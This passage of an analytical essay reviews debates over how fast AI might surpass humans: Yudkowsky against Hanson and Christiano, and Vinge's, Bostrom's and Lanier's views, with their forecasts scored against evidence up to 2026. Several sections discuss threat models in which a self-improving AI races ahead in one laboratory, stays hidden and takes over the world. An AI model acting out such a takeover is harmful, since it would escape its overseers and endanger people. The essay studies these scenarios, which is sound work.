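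Yudkowsky called the comparison with Engelbart's work "flabbergasting". He could not see how a computer mouse resembled a larger prefrontal cortex, the part of the brain most involved in planning. Engelbart's case is good evidence about tools that leave the thinking to people, but much weaker evidence about a machine that does the thinking. Because Engelbart lost his funding, it is also hard to know how far his own loop of self-improvement could have gone.

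### Inside views, outside views and abstractions

Yudkowsky thought the right forecasting method depended on the problem. If every part of a system behaves predictably, engineers can calculate an unprecedented result, as they did for the first moon rocket. If a project resembles many earlier ones and planners tend to be too optimistic, it is better to take the "outside view" and forecast from how similar cases went, ignoring the details of the present one. He thought AI was too new for either method. For such cases he recommended a "weak inside view", in which the forecaster works through the causes but draws only loose conclusions, and only where the arguments lean heavily one way.

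He gave the example of chip engineers whose minds run a million times faster. He was confident that progress would speed up, because human thought had been a main cause of Moore's law, but he would not say by how much or what shape the curve would have.

Hanson disliked this contrast between deep causes and surface similarities. He argued that all reasoning leaves out some details, and that which details matter depends on the purpose. A person needs to know a hammer's length and the mass of its head to work out how hard it hits. Knowing that it is long and conducts electricity is enough to see why nobody should hold it up in a thunderstorm. Hanson relied on abstractions from the study of economic growth because thousands of researchers had tested them over decades. Yudkowsky had developed his own abstractions, and Hanson wanted to see them succeed on familiar cases before anyone applied them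 to distant ones.

Yudkowsky replied that the decision to group AI with farming and industry already contained most of the conclusion. He compared predicting that hemlock will kill Socrates because it has killed other people with predicting it from what the poison does to nerves and muscles. The second method would work even if nobody had ever drunk hemlock, but it needs a great deal of well-tested biochemistry, and in 2008 there was no comparable science of self-improving machines.

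Yudkowsky also asked Hanson how anyone could have foreseen the effects of human intelligence using only ideas tested before humans existed. Hanson conceded that an observer at the time might not have had good enough ideas to do it. His rule protects forecasters from attractive but untested theories, but it sometimes makes them miss something new. Forecasters still need that protection despite Yudkowsky's example, because most things that look revolutionary in advance never change the world as much as brains did.

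### Testing the theory on evolution

Yudkowsky used "optimisation" to mean the ability to find rare good designs among a huge number of possible ones. Natural selection does this very slowly, while people do it much faster by thinking. His central observation was that the process doing the optimising had hardly ever changed itself. Natural selection produced brains, and brains produced science, but scientists still had brains much like those of the first farmers. Sex and writing were rare exceptions because they improved the processes that had produced them.

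Hanson used this theory to make predictions about history. If changes to the optimising process matter most, growth should have sped up most with the arrival of natural selection and of human culture, and next most with cells, sex, writing and science. He compared this with five major events in the fossil record, from the first cells 3.8 billion years ago to the first animals 0.6 billion years ago. Perhaps two of the five were in the second group, and none were in the first. The theory also seemed to imply that writing led to farming, which Hanson thought was backwards. Few early farmers could write, and what people wrote did little to help farmers.

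Yudkowsky admitted that he had never thought of deriving such predictions, but said that population and output were the wrong things to measure. If the supply of prey is fixed, a new kind of wolf that hunts 20 per cent better but uses 10 per cent more energy could replace the old kind and leave fewer wolves than before. He would have preferred to measure how quickly a new adaptation replaces an old one. Hanson answered that he hoped Yudkowsky had other data, since he could not otherwise see where Yudkowsky's confidence came from.

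The wolf example is a good reason not to infer the speed of evolution from the number of animals, but it also leaves the theory without a historical test. Yudkowsky said he needed less evidence because he was making only a rough prediction. However, "sudden" was still a claim about speed, and a theory that makes no firm predictions about past speeds gives little support to a claim about future speed.

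### The model of researchers on their own computers

Human progress had been roughly exponential while brains stayed the same, so Yudkowsky expected faster-than-exponential progress once minds could improve themselves. He compared this to a bond, which pays the same amount every year if the owner spends the interest but produces compound growth if the owner reinvests it.

He also offered a small model. Let computing power be y, and suppose that human researchers make it grow as y = eᵗ. If the researchers run on the latest computers themselves, he wrote, then

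dy/dt = eʸ

y = −ln(C − t)

where C is a constant, and y becomes infinite when t reaches C. These equations are right if y is the amount of thinking the researchers have done, measured in their own time. For computing power, the same assumptions give dy/dt = y² and y = 1/(C − t). The infinity remains, but the corrected model is simply the doubling calculation of 1996 in continuous form, which Yudkowsky had told Hanson was not a technical argument.

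Hanson preferred a growth model with a single quantity of labour, which combined the number of workers with their hours, training and speed. Yudkowsky objected that more workers cannot always substitute for faster ones, just as nine women cannot have a baby in one month. He argued that a laboratory with a hundred times the computing power could run its researchers a hundred times faster, run a hundred times as many, or combine the two, so it must gain at least as much as it would from the speedup alone. This is a good reason to model speed and numbers separately, although waiting for experiments and factories would still limit the gain.

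Hanson distrusted models that include only two factors that speed each other up. Usually dozens of factors develop together, he said, with several such loops among them, and the result is still exponential growth with rare jumps to a faster rate. He compared Yudkowsky's argument to a start-up's "hockey-stick" forecast, in which sales stay flat and then shoot upwards. The founders may find that half their models predict huge profits, but this doesn't give them a 50 per cent chance of success, since very few investments of a million dollars return billions. Yudkowsky answered that a few companies, such as Microsoft and Google, do succeed on that scale, and that he expected most AIs to fail too.

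### One machine or the whole economy

By the end of the debate, Hanson thought the main disagreement was about locality, meaning whether one machine could race ahead by itself or the whole economy would speed up together. He accepted that the whole economy might grow several hundred times faster. But he saw a less than 1 per cent chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful.

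Hanson's reason was that useful innovations spread. Humans did not share their better brains with chimpanzees because the two species could not exchange genes, but people can copy one another's farms and factories. He expected AI to depend mostly on "content", the many small pieces of knowledge in a system, which developers could trade if they used common standards. A local takeoff would need a rapid series of deep insights into "architecture". Even twenty insights that each doubled a system's ability would multiply it only about a million times. Hanson thought a machine would need roughly ten billion times the capacity of one person to take over the world, since it would face about that many people, and reaching that capacity from human level would take 33 doublings.

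The last estimate assumes that people could combine their abilities against the machine. Ten billion is probably too high a requirement, because a small army can defeat a much larger but badly organised population. The estimate still gives a figure for the increase in ability that Yudkowsky's scenario required.

Yudkowsky replied that AI programs could not easily share what they had learned. Even two copies of one program that each formed a concept of an apple might store it differently, and sharing between programs with different architectures would be much harder. In 2008 no developer could buy ready-made "cognitive content" and plug it into a new system. An AI could improve its own code far more easily than it could sell the improvement, so it would keep its gains. He added that people would be in danger even if Hanson was right about sharing, because a community of AIs could exchange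 improvements that human brains could not use.

### What each conceded

Hanson agreed that machine intelligence would have almost unprecedented effects, that it would more likely than not arrive within a century, and that historical trends were suggestive but not strong evidence. He thought there was a 25 to 50 percent chance that his own series of growth modes would not continue roughly as before.

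Yudkowsky called Hanson's warning about untested abstractions "a strong point". He also accepted that nobody could calculate the course of a takeoff, and said his core argument would still hold if a takeoff lasted two years instead of a week. Hanson pointed out that this would make a large practical difference, because if the AI became visible after the first year, the world might have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that projects had stayed secret for two years before.

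More usefully, he named outcomes that his analysis ruled out. One was a crude AI improving itself from stupidity to the level of a very clever person and then stopping. Another was programmers pushing an AI smoothly past that level, into mildly superhuman ability, without the AI coming to understand its own workings and setting off an intelligence explosion. He accepted that programmers could push an AI smoothly up to average human ability if it already used huge amounts of hardware, but said this would count somewhat against him.

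The last case is a fair description of how AI developed up to the early 2020s. It is harder to judge whether AI has since entered the forbidden region, because the best systems of 2026 far exceed most people at some tasks and fail at others that people find easy. Hanson's question about what "X times human" means therefore still matters.

Hanson has been closer to right about sharing so far. Developers now routinely start from a model someone else trained, which is very close to the ready-made content that Yudkowsky thought they could not buy. Most leading systems also use variants of one architecture, and rivals often match a new ability within months. These systems depend on enormous amounts of human writing, which also supports Hanson's emphasis on content, although CYC, the project he admired, was the wrong way to collect it. Yudkowsky was closer to right in expecting that human-like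 skill in one field would require a system able to learn many others. Hanson thought emulations of human brains would probably come before hand-coded AI, but nobody has made such an emulation.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky

The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued for gradual change in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*. Using one of the units Hanson had suggested twenty years before, he predicted that world output would double over some complete four-year interval before it first doubled within a single year. An economy that doubles in four years grows by about 19 per cent a year, so his "slow" takeoff would still be far faster than the world economy has ever grown.

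Christiano reasoned that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, which should already have very large effects. Likewise, AI that is mediocre at self-improvement would come before AI that is great at it. In comments on the essay, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) disagreed about whether a slightly worse machine would have only slightly smaller effects. Yudkowsky thought that a system could contain 95 per cent of the necessary technology without having even 10 per cent of the impact. An hour before the first nuclear reactor went critical, it was close to critical but produced hardly any useful power. He also knew of no cryptocurrency from the year before Bitcoin that had most of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

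Yudkowsky and Christiano spent longest on the analogy of chimpanzees and humans. Yudkowsky pointed out that fairly small changes to an ape's brain had led to spacecraft, while chimpanzees had made no progress toward reaching the Moon. Christiano answered that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so simple improvements in those abilities could remain unused. AI companies, by contrast, look for anything that makes their products more useful. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares evolution to a company that makes excellent products but has forgotten to hire salespeople. Its sales could leap once it hired them, but a company that cared about profit would have done so earlier.

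This answer weakens the analogy but doesn't show that AI will improve gradually. Yudkowsky objected that evolution had still produced a small change that opened up many fields at once, so a company might find one too. But we can't tell from that case how often developers will find such changes, or whether weaker versions will appear first.

Christiano's test is precise, but it may settle the matter too late to be useful. World output still grows by about 3 per cent a year, so neither kind of doubling has happened. Yudkowsky expected output to keep growing at its usual rate until an AI suddenly ended the world, partly because he thought regulators would delay useful products such as self-driving cars. Ordinary growth fits his forecast but gives it no particular support, because it fits equally well with AI never becoming dangerous.

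Other evidence since 2021 mostly favours Christiano. AI systems became useful step by step, and weaker ones had large commercial effects before stronger ones arrived. The Epoch Capabilities Index rose steadily for two years after its pace changed in 2024. As Christiano had predicted, AI also began helping with AI research while people still had to direct most of it. None of this rules out a later jump, which Yudkowsky always expected to come when machines could do the research themselves.

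One direct comparison, however, favoured Yudkowsky. In 2021 he and Christiano discussed whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky gave it at least 16 per cent and Christiano about 8. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached that standard in July 2025. For someone who had trusted the two men equally, this result would make Yudkowsky's view about twice as likely as Christiano's. That is modest evidence, and both had thought the result improbable.

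### Choosing the comparison

Astral Codex Ten calls the exchange of examples "reference class tennis". If AI is an economic revolution like farming or industry, the change should take decades or longer. If AI is an evolutionary step like the one from chimpanzees to humans, or an invention like the nuclear bomb, it should be abrupt. Christiano preferred chess programs, ships and world output, while Yudkowsky preferred the Wright brothers, Bitcoin and AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players.

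Most of the examples can support either side, depending on what a person decides to measure, so choosing examples is only part of the difficulty.

| Case | Gradual change | Sudden change |
|---|---|---|
| Human origins | Brain size, over millions of years | Control over other species, mostly in the last 10,000 years |
| Powered flight | Knowledge of wings and control, over decades | First sustained powered flight, in 1903 |
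| Nuclear weapons | Understanding of fission, from 1938 | Power of the largest bomb, in 1945 |
| Chess computers | Playing strength, over decades | Match against the world champion, lost in 1996 and won in 1997 |

Timescales are just as flexible. Astral Codex Ten matches the 500 million years since complex animals appeared with the 66 years from the start of AI research to 2021. In this admittedly forced comparison, the seven million years between chimpanzees and humans correspond to about one year of AI research. Counting from the first cells instead would shorten that to about six weeks.

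The outside view works well for predicting delays in building projects because forecasters agree on which projects are similar and have records of thousands of them. For AI, there are only a handful of cases and no agreed way to choose between them. A forecaster can still give some weight to several classes of past cases and use each for the question it fits best. The spread of earlier technologies, for example, is better evidence about how quickly firms will adopt AI than about how quickly an AI can rewrite its software.

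Forecasts based on a model of the machine can also depend on the choice of scale. In 2008 Yudkowsky argued that a takeoff, if it happened at all, would probably take less than a week or more than a century, because the range between them was so narrow. He was using a logarithmic scale from the Planck time, the smallest interval with a clear meaning in physics, to the age of the universe. The range from a week to a century takes up only 6 per cent of that scale's 61 powers of ten, but two-thirds of a logarithmic scale from one day to a thousand years. The second scale suits the question better because training runs, experiments and chip factories take days to years, and on it a takeoff of months or years is no longer surprising.

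## Unknowability and wishful thinking as grounds for doubt

Both ways of forecasting a takeoff, from history and from a model of the machine, assume that people can work out something about how superhuman minds would behave. Vinge cast doubt on that assumption in a 1993 essay. In the version titled *Technological Singularity*, he called the arrival of such minds a point where "our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules" (Vinge, 1993).

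### The opaque wall

Vinge thought science-fiction writers were the first to notice how hard it was to predict what would follow the Singularity, because they try to describe in detail what technology might do. They could once put incomprehensible civilisations millions of years in the future, but now their most careful extrapolations ran into "an opaque wall across the future" much sooner. Vinge compared the gap between people and the posthumans who would come after them with the gap between animals and people. His critics took up a version in which people would be as clueless about posthumans as goldfish are about people.

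A hard takeoff happens largely after machines pass human level, so someone who thinks nothing beyond that point is knowable has no grounds for expecting it to last either two days or twenty years. In his essay, Vinge claims both that nothing beyond that point is knowable and that the transition will be very fast.

In his 1998 replies, Vinge retreated to the weaker claim that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable" than before. He said he had no "killer argument" against his critics, though his intuition still favoured the stronger claim. The weaker claim is much easier to accept, since it implies only that forecasts will have a wider margin of error.

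Hanson objected that the goldfish comparison ranks all minds on a single scale and assumes that none can understand a mind far above it. He thought the important difference was whether a mind can handle abstract ideas. Goldfish can't, but people have general language and can follow a description of almost anything if it is detailed enough. He thought only the usual "fog of possibilities" made the future hard to foresee.

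Sullivan granted that some ideas might have too many parts for a human memory to hold, and that other minds might think faster. But he considered these differences of degree, like those between an old computer and a new one. He had seen no evidence that minds above the human level would differ from ours in kind, as a computer differs from a wristwatch.

These arguments are about what people could eventually understand, but a forecaster needs an answer in time to use it. If a mind thinks a million times faster than a person, a person would need about 2,700 years to follow one day of its thoughts step by step.

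Vinge had also come to find a tamer kind of superhuman plausible. Its conscious mind might be no deeper than a person's, but vast unconscious processing would give it extraordinarily good "intuition". People might understand its decisions without being able to reproduce the hunches behind them.

### What people might still predict

The quantum physicist Michael Nielsen asked what "unknowable" means. People can predict something about the future whenever they have reason to think some outcomes are more likely than others. Before the 1996 US presidential election, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the available information made it very likely. Calling the future completely unpredictable would mean giving every possible future the same odds, which is a much stronger claim than calling it very uncertain.

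Nielsen also pointed out that even a superintelligence would face limits. Signalling faster than light would let people send messages into the past, so it is very probably impossible for any mind. In 1982 two groups of researchers used facts that physicists had known since the 1920s to show that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. Computer scientists have proved that no ordinary or quantum computer can efficiently solve a problem called Succinct Circuit Value.

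Nielsen admitted that these limits were perhaps not very interesting, and he wasn't sure how much anyone could say about future institutions. The limits are even less useful for predicting the speed of a takeoff, because one that took a week would break no known law of physics. His computing example also weakens Sullivan's argument. A computer could solve Succinct Circuit Value with enough time and memory, but even modest cases need far more than it could ever have. Similarly, a person might be able to understand a superhuman plan in principle, but need far more time and memory than any person could have.

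In his posts with colleagues, Finney read the animal comparison more hopefully. Insects understand nothing about people, but their instincts contain a rough model of the world that often works on people well enough for the insects' needs. Butterflies avoid large animals, including people trying to catch them, while lice and cockroaches thrive around humans. Finney concluded that people might predict simple things about posthumans without understanding their thoughts.

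The butterfly comparison is less comforting than it sounds, because natural selection shaped the butterfly's caution over a huge number of generations spent among large animals, while people would be meeting superhuman minds for the first time. An insect has no instinct to avoid a new insecticide, and people would be similarly unprepared for a sudden takeoff.

Bostrom objected on practical grounds that if it is impossible to know anything about the world after superintelligence, nobody has a reason to try to make the transition go well, because nobody can tell what any present action would lead to. A person therefore can't consistently claim total ignorance and also campaign for a particular outcome, though this doesn't prove that the future is knowable.

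Bostrom thought people could predict a good deal about a superintelligence. It would probably colonise space in every direction at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. It could also make the world fit its values, so anyone who knew those values would know roughly what to expect. Unless someone made a serious mistake, those values would be its creators'. He granted that a superintelligence could want nothing except park benches, but found it hard to see why anyone would build one like that.

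Bostrom's argument depends heavily on the condition about mistakes. Developers now shape an AI's behaviour through training and can't write in a goal directly, so their wishes are a less reliable guide than the argument requires. Knowing a superintelligence's values would also help more in predicting how it would change the world than in predicting how soon it would do so.

Michael Lorrey, another member of the list, thought the Singularity would always stay ahead of people, like a horizon, because they would be able to imagine more of the future as technology improved their minds. Vinge agreed that it would look this way to someone who became greater than human, but objected that "horizon" implied the traveller remained the same person. He compared the change to an embryo becoming a child, which is more than an improved embryo. Lorrey's picture also requires people to improve about as fast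 as the machines, which they might do in a soft takeoff but not in a hard one inside a single laboratory.

### When humility ends a discussion

Sandberg complained that many discussions ended with the remark that nobody can predict anything about the world after the Singularity, just as religious believers end an inquiry with "It is the Will of God". Hanson agreed. He said the word "unknowable" had stopped a great many intelligent people from thinking past a certain point, and that Vinge's fans regularly rebuked those who tried. He asked Vinge to rebuke those fans. Vinge did not do so in his reply, but he said he enjoyed such speculation himself and that it would be vital in a soft takeoff.

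Yudkowsky's humility was also selective. In his 1998 commentary, he wrote that he couldn't model the Singularity, but he still listed "facts" about it, by which he said he meant informed guesses. One was that it happens to every intelligent race in the universe that doesn't destroy itself first. He added that one race in a thousand is built for a long delay, although nobody has observed another intelligent race.

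Yudkowsky also argued that any rational objection to creating a superintelligence would occur to the superintelligence, which would then act on it. This reply works equally well against every objection, so it can't separate good objections from bad ones. It also assumes that morality is a matter of truth, as Yudkowsky acknowledged, and that a superintelligence would care about morality. He later planned to make his seed AI "Friendly", which would be unnecessary if a superintelligence would reliably act well by itself.

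### Earlier dreams of transcendence

The novelist David Brin placed the Singularity in a long tradition of hopes that people could reach a higher state, first through prayer and moral discipline and later through science. His recent examples included Marxism, Freudian psychology, eugenics, nuclear power "too cheap to meter", space colonies and internet anonymity. He noticed that their enthusiasts often felt contempt for the society around them.

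Brin then said that he too thought a singularity was highly likely, because the alternative was "simply too awful to accept". He thought weapons of mass destruction were spreading so quickly that only a rapid growth in wisdom could save civilisation. That is a good reason to want people to become wiser, but it doesn't make them more likely to do so.

In several of Brin's cases, the technology was built. Nuclear power stations produce electricity, and people encrypt messages every day, but neither technology brought the new way of life that enthusiasts expected. His list is therefore better evidence against the idea that superintelligence would solve humanity's problems than against the idea that someone will build it. It provides almost no evidence about how fast a takeoff would be.

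Broderick thought it a pity that the forecast dates fell so close to those of religious prophets, and asked whether the Singularity was just another delusion about salvation by a machine. He still wanted people to think hard about it, since they might otherwise lose the chance to influence it. Broderick (2012) later accepted the resemblance openly, imagining a future that was "neither Apocalypse nor Parousia but some secular mix of both". (The Parousia is the Second Coming of Christ.)

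Max More found "the essence of Christian apocalyptic and millenarian hopes" in the idea of the Singularity, and concluded that something so attractive needed critical examination. His objections are about research, money and institutions, and don't depend on whether anyone finds the Singularity attractive.

Vinge suspected that he had entered the field hoping logic and technology would lead to conclusions that met "some kind of inner needs". Yudkowsky's commentary moved him, which made him wary of it. Yudkowsky presented the Singularity as both good and inevitable. Vinge saw the same combination behind many of the most persuasive ideologies, though he added that it is sometimes true. In his own 1993 essay, he had argued that competition made the Singularity unavoidable if it was possible at all, but he also gave human extinction as a possible result.

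Wishful thinking can also lead people to forecast slow change. Vinge observed that people found superhuman intelligence a comforting goal when they imagined it a million years away, but unsettling when it might come within decades.

### Trusting one's own field

On 18 September 1998 Yudkowsky posted a parody of the debate in the style of the King James Bible. Each speaker describes the Singularity in terms of his own work. Vinge, the mathematician, sees a process that refers to itself and breaks every model. Drexler sees complete control over matter. Hanson, the economist, expects a fast but knowable revolution like earlier ones. Science-fiction authors, who have watched the government mishandle the space programme, expect a lack of infrastructure to bring down the superintelligent. Yudkowsky included himself as a "cognitive engineer" who exalts the Singularity because he loves intelligence.

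More had made the same point seriously when he wrote that computer scientists find overnight transformation easier to believe in than economists do. Hanson knew how inventions spread through an economy, and Yudkowsky knew more about programs, so the parody doesn't show that everyone was equally wrong. But a sudden transformation of the world would need several things to go right, in software, hardware, manufacturing and society. Someone who is 90 per cent sure of one step and 60 per cent sure of each of three others should put the whole at about 19 per cent, if the steps are independent.

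Mitchell Porter offered his own forecast on 20 September, saying he had discovered what would really happen by listing the possibilities and flipping a coin. His seven definite answers included that superintelligence would arrive within decades and that human beings would find it incomprehensible. The list reads much like the serious forecasts, even though seven independent coin flips have only a 1 in 128 chance of all giving the right answer.

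### Lanier's attack and the replies

The best-known comparison with religion came from outside this circle. In *One Half a Manifesto*, Jaron Lanier (2000) attacked a set of beliefs he called "cybernetic totalism". He was a computer scientist and a pioneer of virtual reality, so many of the people he was criticising were his friends and colleagues. The first belief was that patterns of information are the best way to understand reality, and the last was an "eschatology", a doctrine about the end of the world, in which computers would become masters of matter and life, perhaps around 2020.

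Lanier accused the believers of treating history as predestined. He thought that treating technology as autonomous let people avoid responsibility for what they built. He also doubted that people could recognise a superior mind if they met one, and offered dog shows as evidence of how badly they judge non-human minds. He argued that a program could pass for intelligent because its users had made themselves stupider to suit it, as when people borrow money unnecessarily to satisfy credit-rating software.

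His main factual argument, which he asked readers to judge separately from the rest, was that computers kept getting faster but software hardly improved. Ten years earlier, indexing the files on his laptop had taken an hour. On a far faster machine it now took all night, partly because disk capacity had grown faster than the speed of the connections to the disks. He also argued that any part of a system that can change quickly can't change very much. Germs soon develop resistance to a drug, but they would take a very long time to evolve into owls. For the same reason, he doubted that a neural network would rewrite its own operating system just because it had grown huge.

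This was a good argument against expecting faster chips to produce intelligence by themselves. But neural networks did become huge and now write working programs, which counts against Lanier's pessimism about software. The year 2020 also passed without a cataclysm, and that is evidence against the believers he described.

Kurzweil answered in Edge's *One Half an Argument* that Lanier suffered from "engineer's pessimism". People absorbed in the difficulties of today's work, he said, often fail to see where their field is heading. He cited biochemists who, in 1985, had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the human genome and doubted that anyone could finish it in 15 years. But if the amount transcribed doubled every year, the work would take about 14 years, and scientists did announce a draft in 2000. Kurzweil had chosen a case in which the optimists were right, but pessimists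 would have been right about nuclear power "too cheap to meter", an example from Brin's list.

Lanier (2000), in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil*, questioned whether such trends could predict anything, or whether people were connecting arbitrarily chosen milestones. Other replies were mostly about tone. An editor at the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, gave an admittedly uncharitable summary of Lanier's argument: "I am right and virtuous, and you are all evil and deluded." On the Extropians list, where Lanier might have expected a hostile reception, Dan Fabulich called the essay "a fantastically good piece of work".

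Lanier had said that the eschatology seemed to follow inevitably from the worldview of the philosopher Daniel Dennett and the biologist Richard Dawkins. Dennett told him to "grow up and do some real criticism", according to Jacques Du Pasquier, who quoted the reply on the same list in 2002. But in the same reply Dennett dismissed the hope of physical immortality soon through cell repair as a foolish fantasy. He evidently accepted some of the beliefs Lanier had bundled together, but not all the hopes that went with them.

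### What a resemblance to religion can show

Wishful thinking makes a believer's testimony less valuable, but it isn't evidence that the belief is false, because a person's hopes don't affect what machines can do. Suppose someone gives a hard takeoff a 20 per cent chance, then learns that a careful analyst expects one. If the analyst would predict a hard takeoff 80 per cent of the time when one was coming and 20 per cent of the time when it wasn't, the chance rises to 50 per cent. If an enthusiast would predict one 80 per cent of the time either way, the enthusiast's prediction leaves the chance at 20 per cent.

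The arguments of sceptics who dislike the idea of a Singularity also have to be judged on their merits. Lanier wrote that his refusal to treat computers as deserving empathy rested ultimately on his "particular faith", but that doesn't make his point about slow indexing wrong.

Some features of failed prophecies do count against a forecast, such as a date that moves whenever it passes or a claim that no event could contradict. People can check for these without guessing at anyone's motives. Yudkowsky had "Singularity 2005" on T-shirts, but he called the date a target, so missing it showed little. Good and Vinge both gave dates by which their forecasts could be tested, and Good's has already failed.

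## Stated odds, signs to watch for and plans under uncertainty

Few of the early writers stated their confidence as a number. Most gave a date, a ranking or a conditional promise, and some of these are much easier to check than others.

| Writer | Claim | Main reason | By October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine more probable than not within the twentieth century | Electronic parts are far faster than neurons, if enough of them work in parallel | Date passed, no such machine |
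| Vinge, 1993 | Surprised if greater-than-human intelligence comes before 2005 or after 2030 | Steady progress in hardware | First date passed as he expected, second still open |
| Vinge, September 1998 | Very hard takeoff most likely, no Singularity second | Fast simulation on one side, unmanageable software on the other | No date given |
| Yudkowsky, September 1998 | With a huge project and a brain's worth of computing power, superhuman AI within five years, then a Singularity between one hour and one year later | He thought he could do it | Nobody funded the project |
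| Yudkowsky, 1998 | Singularity in 2005, as a target | His own plans | Date passed, target missed |
| Bostrom, 1998 | A case for superintelligence by about 2033 | Trends in hardware and neuroscience | Still open |
| More, 1998 | Large gains beyond human level might take years, decades or centuries | Human-level minds have not made themselves smarter | No date given |
| Hanson, September 1998 | Has not denied that a Singularity will happen | Past jumps in economic growth | No date given |

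Good's failed forecast counts against him less than it may seem, because "more probable than not" could mean 55 per cent. If one forecaster had given Good's machine a 60 per cent chance and another had given it 20 per cent, the fact that it was not built would favour the second forecaster by only two to one.

More's range excludes only a leap within hours, days or weeks, so it commits him to very little. Hanson was defending himself against John Clark, who had taken him for a disbeliever. Clark had offered him a better argument, that change was slowing down because daily life in advanced countries had changed more between 1899 and 1949 than in the next fifty years. Hanson did not adopt this argument, and in his own paper of June 1998 he had allowed for very fast growth by about 2150.

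According to a *FAQ* from August 1998, many transhumanists, "but by no means all", expected superintelligence in the first half of the twenty-first century. Vinge's and Bostrom's dates were therefore towards the early end of what their readers already believed.

### Vinge's ranking

Vinge's ranking of scenarios by likelihood, which appears among the posts by Finney and colleagues, is the closest thing to betting odds in the 1998 discussion. He wrote it on 15 September, calling such a bet "really foolish now", and Hanson forwarded it to the list the next day. His most likely scenario was a very hard takeoff "with fine-grained distribution", in which superhuman intelligence arises from many small networked processors. The second was that no Singularity would happen. Intelligence amplification tied for third with "Metaman", Gregory Stock's idea of people and machines forming a single superorganism,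 and the fifth entry was a row of dots.

Vinge may have thought a hard takeoff most likely without thinking it more likely than not. Odds of 25, 22, 20, 20 and 13 per cent, for example, would fit his ranking but give his favourite route only one chance in four. The two routes tied for third would together have 40 per cent, and he expected at least one of them to be gentle. His favourite route, a network of small processors, has not produced such an AI so far. The leading AI systems came from companies that trained them in large data centres.

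Vinge claimed less in later talks. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) said the Singularity was "not at all a sure thing" but was the most likely non-catastrophic future. This claim doesn't indicate how likely a catastrophe was, and he took nuclear war and similar disasters seriously.

In 2004, just before Vinge's window opened, the novelist Bruce Sterling called the Singularity an end-of-history notion that "is showing its age", according to the Long Now Foundation (2004). He pointed out that it was almost 2005 and people could still understand the world. He added that computer networks had accelerated wildly while water networks had not, and that the Singularity had no business model. The water example is a good argument against expecting everything to speed up together. But the world still being understandable in 2004 doesn't count against Vinge's forecast, because he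 had said he would be surprised by a Singularity before 2005.

### Bostrom's three dates

Bostrom's paper is easier to check because he broke his forecast into parts. He estimated the brain's computing power by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 5,000 connections each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits a signal, to get roughly 10¹⁷ operations a second. Moravec's estimate, based on the retina, was a thousand times lower. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 performed 1.5 trillion operations a second. If speed doubled every 12 to 18 months, the best machines would reach the lower estimate between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024.

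Both hardware forecasts were right. IBM's Blue Gene/L had passed the lower figure by October 2005, and supercomputers passed the higher one around 2018.

For software, Bostrom made what he called "a wild guess" that by about 2012 neuroscientists would know enough about the brain's basic principles to copy them in a computer, but they did not. He was right that machines would have to learn from a rich stream of data instead of following hand-written rules, but he doubted backpropagation, the standard way of training neural networks. He thought it worked well with up to a few thousand artificial neurons and scaled badly after that. Developers now use it to train systems with billions of adjustable numbers.

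In a March 2008 postscript, Bostrom explained that he had chosen the phrase "the case for" deliberately and that someone could also make a case against. All things considered, he gave superintelligence by 2033 less than a 50 per cent chance, so readers who took the paper as a prediction had overestimated his confidence. He had already moved to a longer period and a lower threshold in *When Machines Outsmart Humans* (2003), where he argued that human-level machine intelligence might well appear within the next half century.

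### An essay from 2050

In his reply to More, Vinge imagined an essay from 2050 on why the Singularity had never been possible, and joked that most analysts by then would say this had been obvious all along. Believers can also use the imagined essay to test themselves.

The exercise makes a believer name a particular cause of failure instead of saying only that something might go wrong. A particular cause should leave traces before 2050, so people can watch for it. The psychologist Gary Klein later popularized a similar exercise among managers, the "premortem", in which a team imagines that its project has failed and works out why.

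Vinge's own answer was Murphy's Counterpoint, his rule that better hardware brings only small gains in software. If that rule holds, the millennium bug is the first famous case of a large system "nibbled to death by rats", and more ambitious systems keep failing for decades.

Vinge discussed a future without a Singularity at greater length in a 2007 talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*. He called it "The Age of Failed Dreams", in which people never find out how to "do the software". According to the Long Now Foundation (2007), which hosted the talk, the main cause was that software kept failing to keep pace with hardware. Vinge saw a practical reason to consider this future, because without a Singularity, plans for more than fifty years ahead could matter a great deal.

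### Scoring the signs

In his answers to More and Sandberg, Vinge named three signs that a Singularity was coming. The first was a change in how people build very large systems. If they kept using predictable engineering methods, he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint. If they turned to non-deterministic, biological methods, a Singularity was likely, and in ten or fifteen years animal terms might be the best way to describe the most powerful systems. He thought people would accept such methods in large enough systems, even where lives were at stake, just as they had long relied on animals.

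This sign has clearly appeared, though about a decade late. Developers train large AI systems instead of writing out their behaviour, and the same request can produce different answers. In 2025 Anthropic researchers published a study of one such system, titled *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Driverless taxis rely on trained networks to recognise pedestrians, so the method has reached life-critical work. People still do conventional engineering, but trained systems now do part of it. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic reported that its Claude models wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026.

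Vinge's second sign was that the most effective research organisations would stop suffering crippling shortages of scientists, engineers and other people who speed up growth. This has not happened. In 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, which suggests that talent is still scarce. Machines have begun to take over some of the work, but Help Net Security (2026) reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours.

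The third sign was "true, persistent technological unemployment", as opposed to jobs moving from one sector to another, and it has not appeared. In 1993 Vinge had expected automation to take over higher and higher levels of work, leaving the productive part to a shrinking elite. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. That gap could be an early trace of what Vinge meant. But it concerns one age group in certain occupations, some of those people may have found other work, and the paper's title states that there was no widespread displacement.

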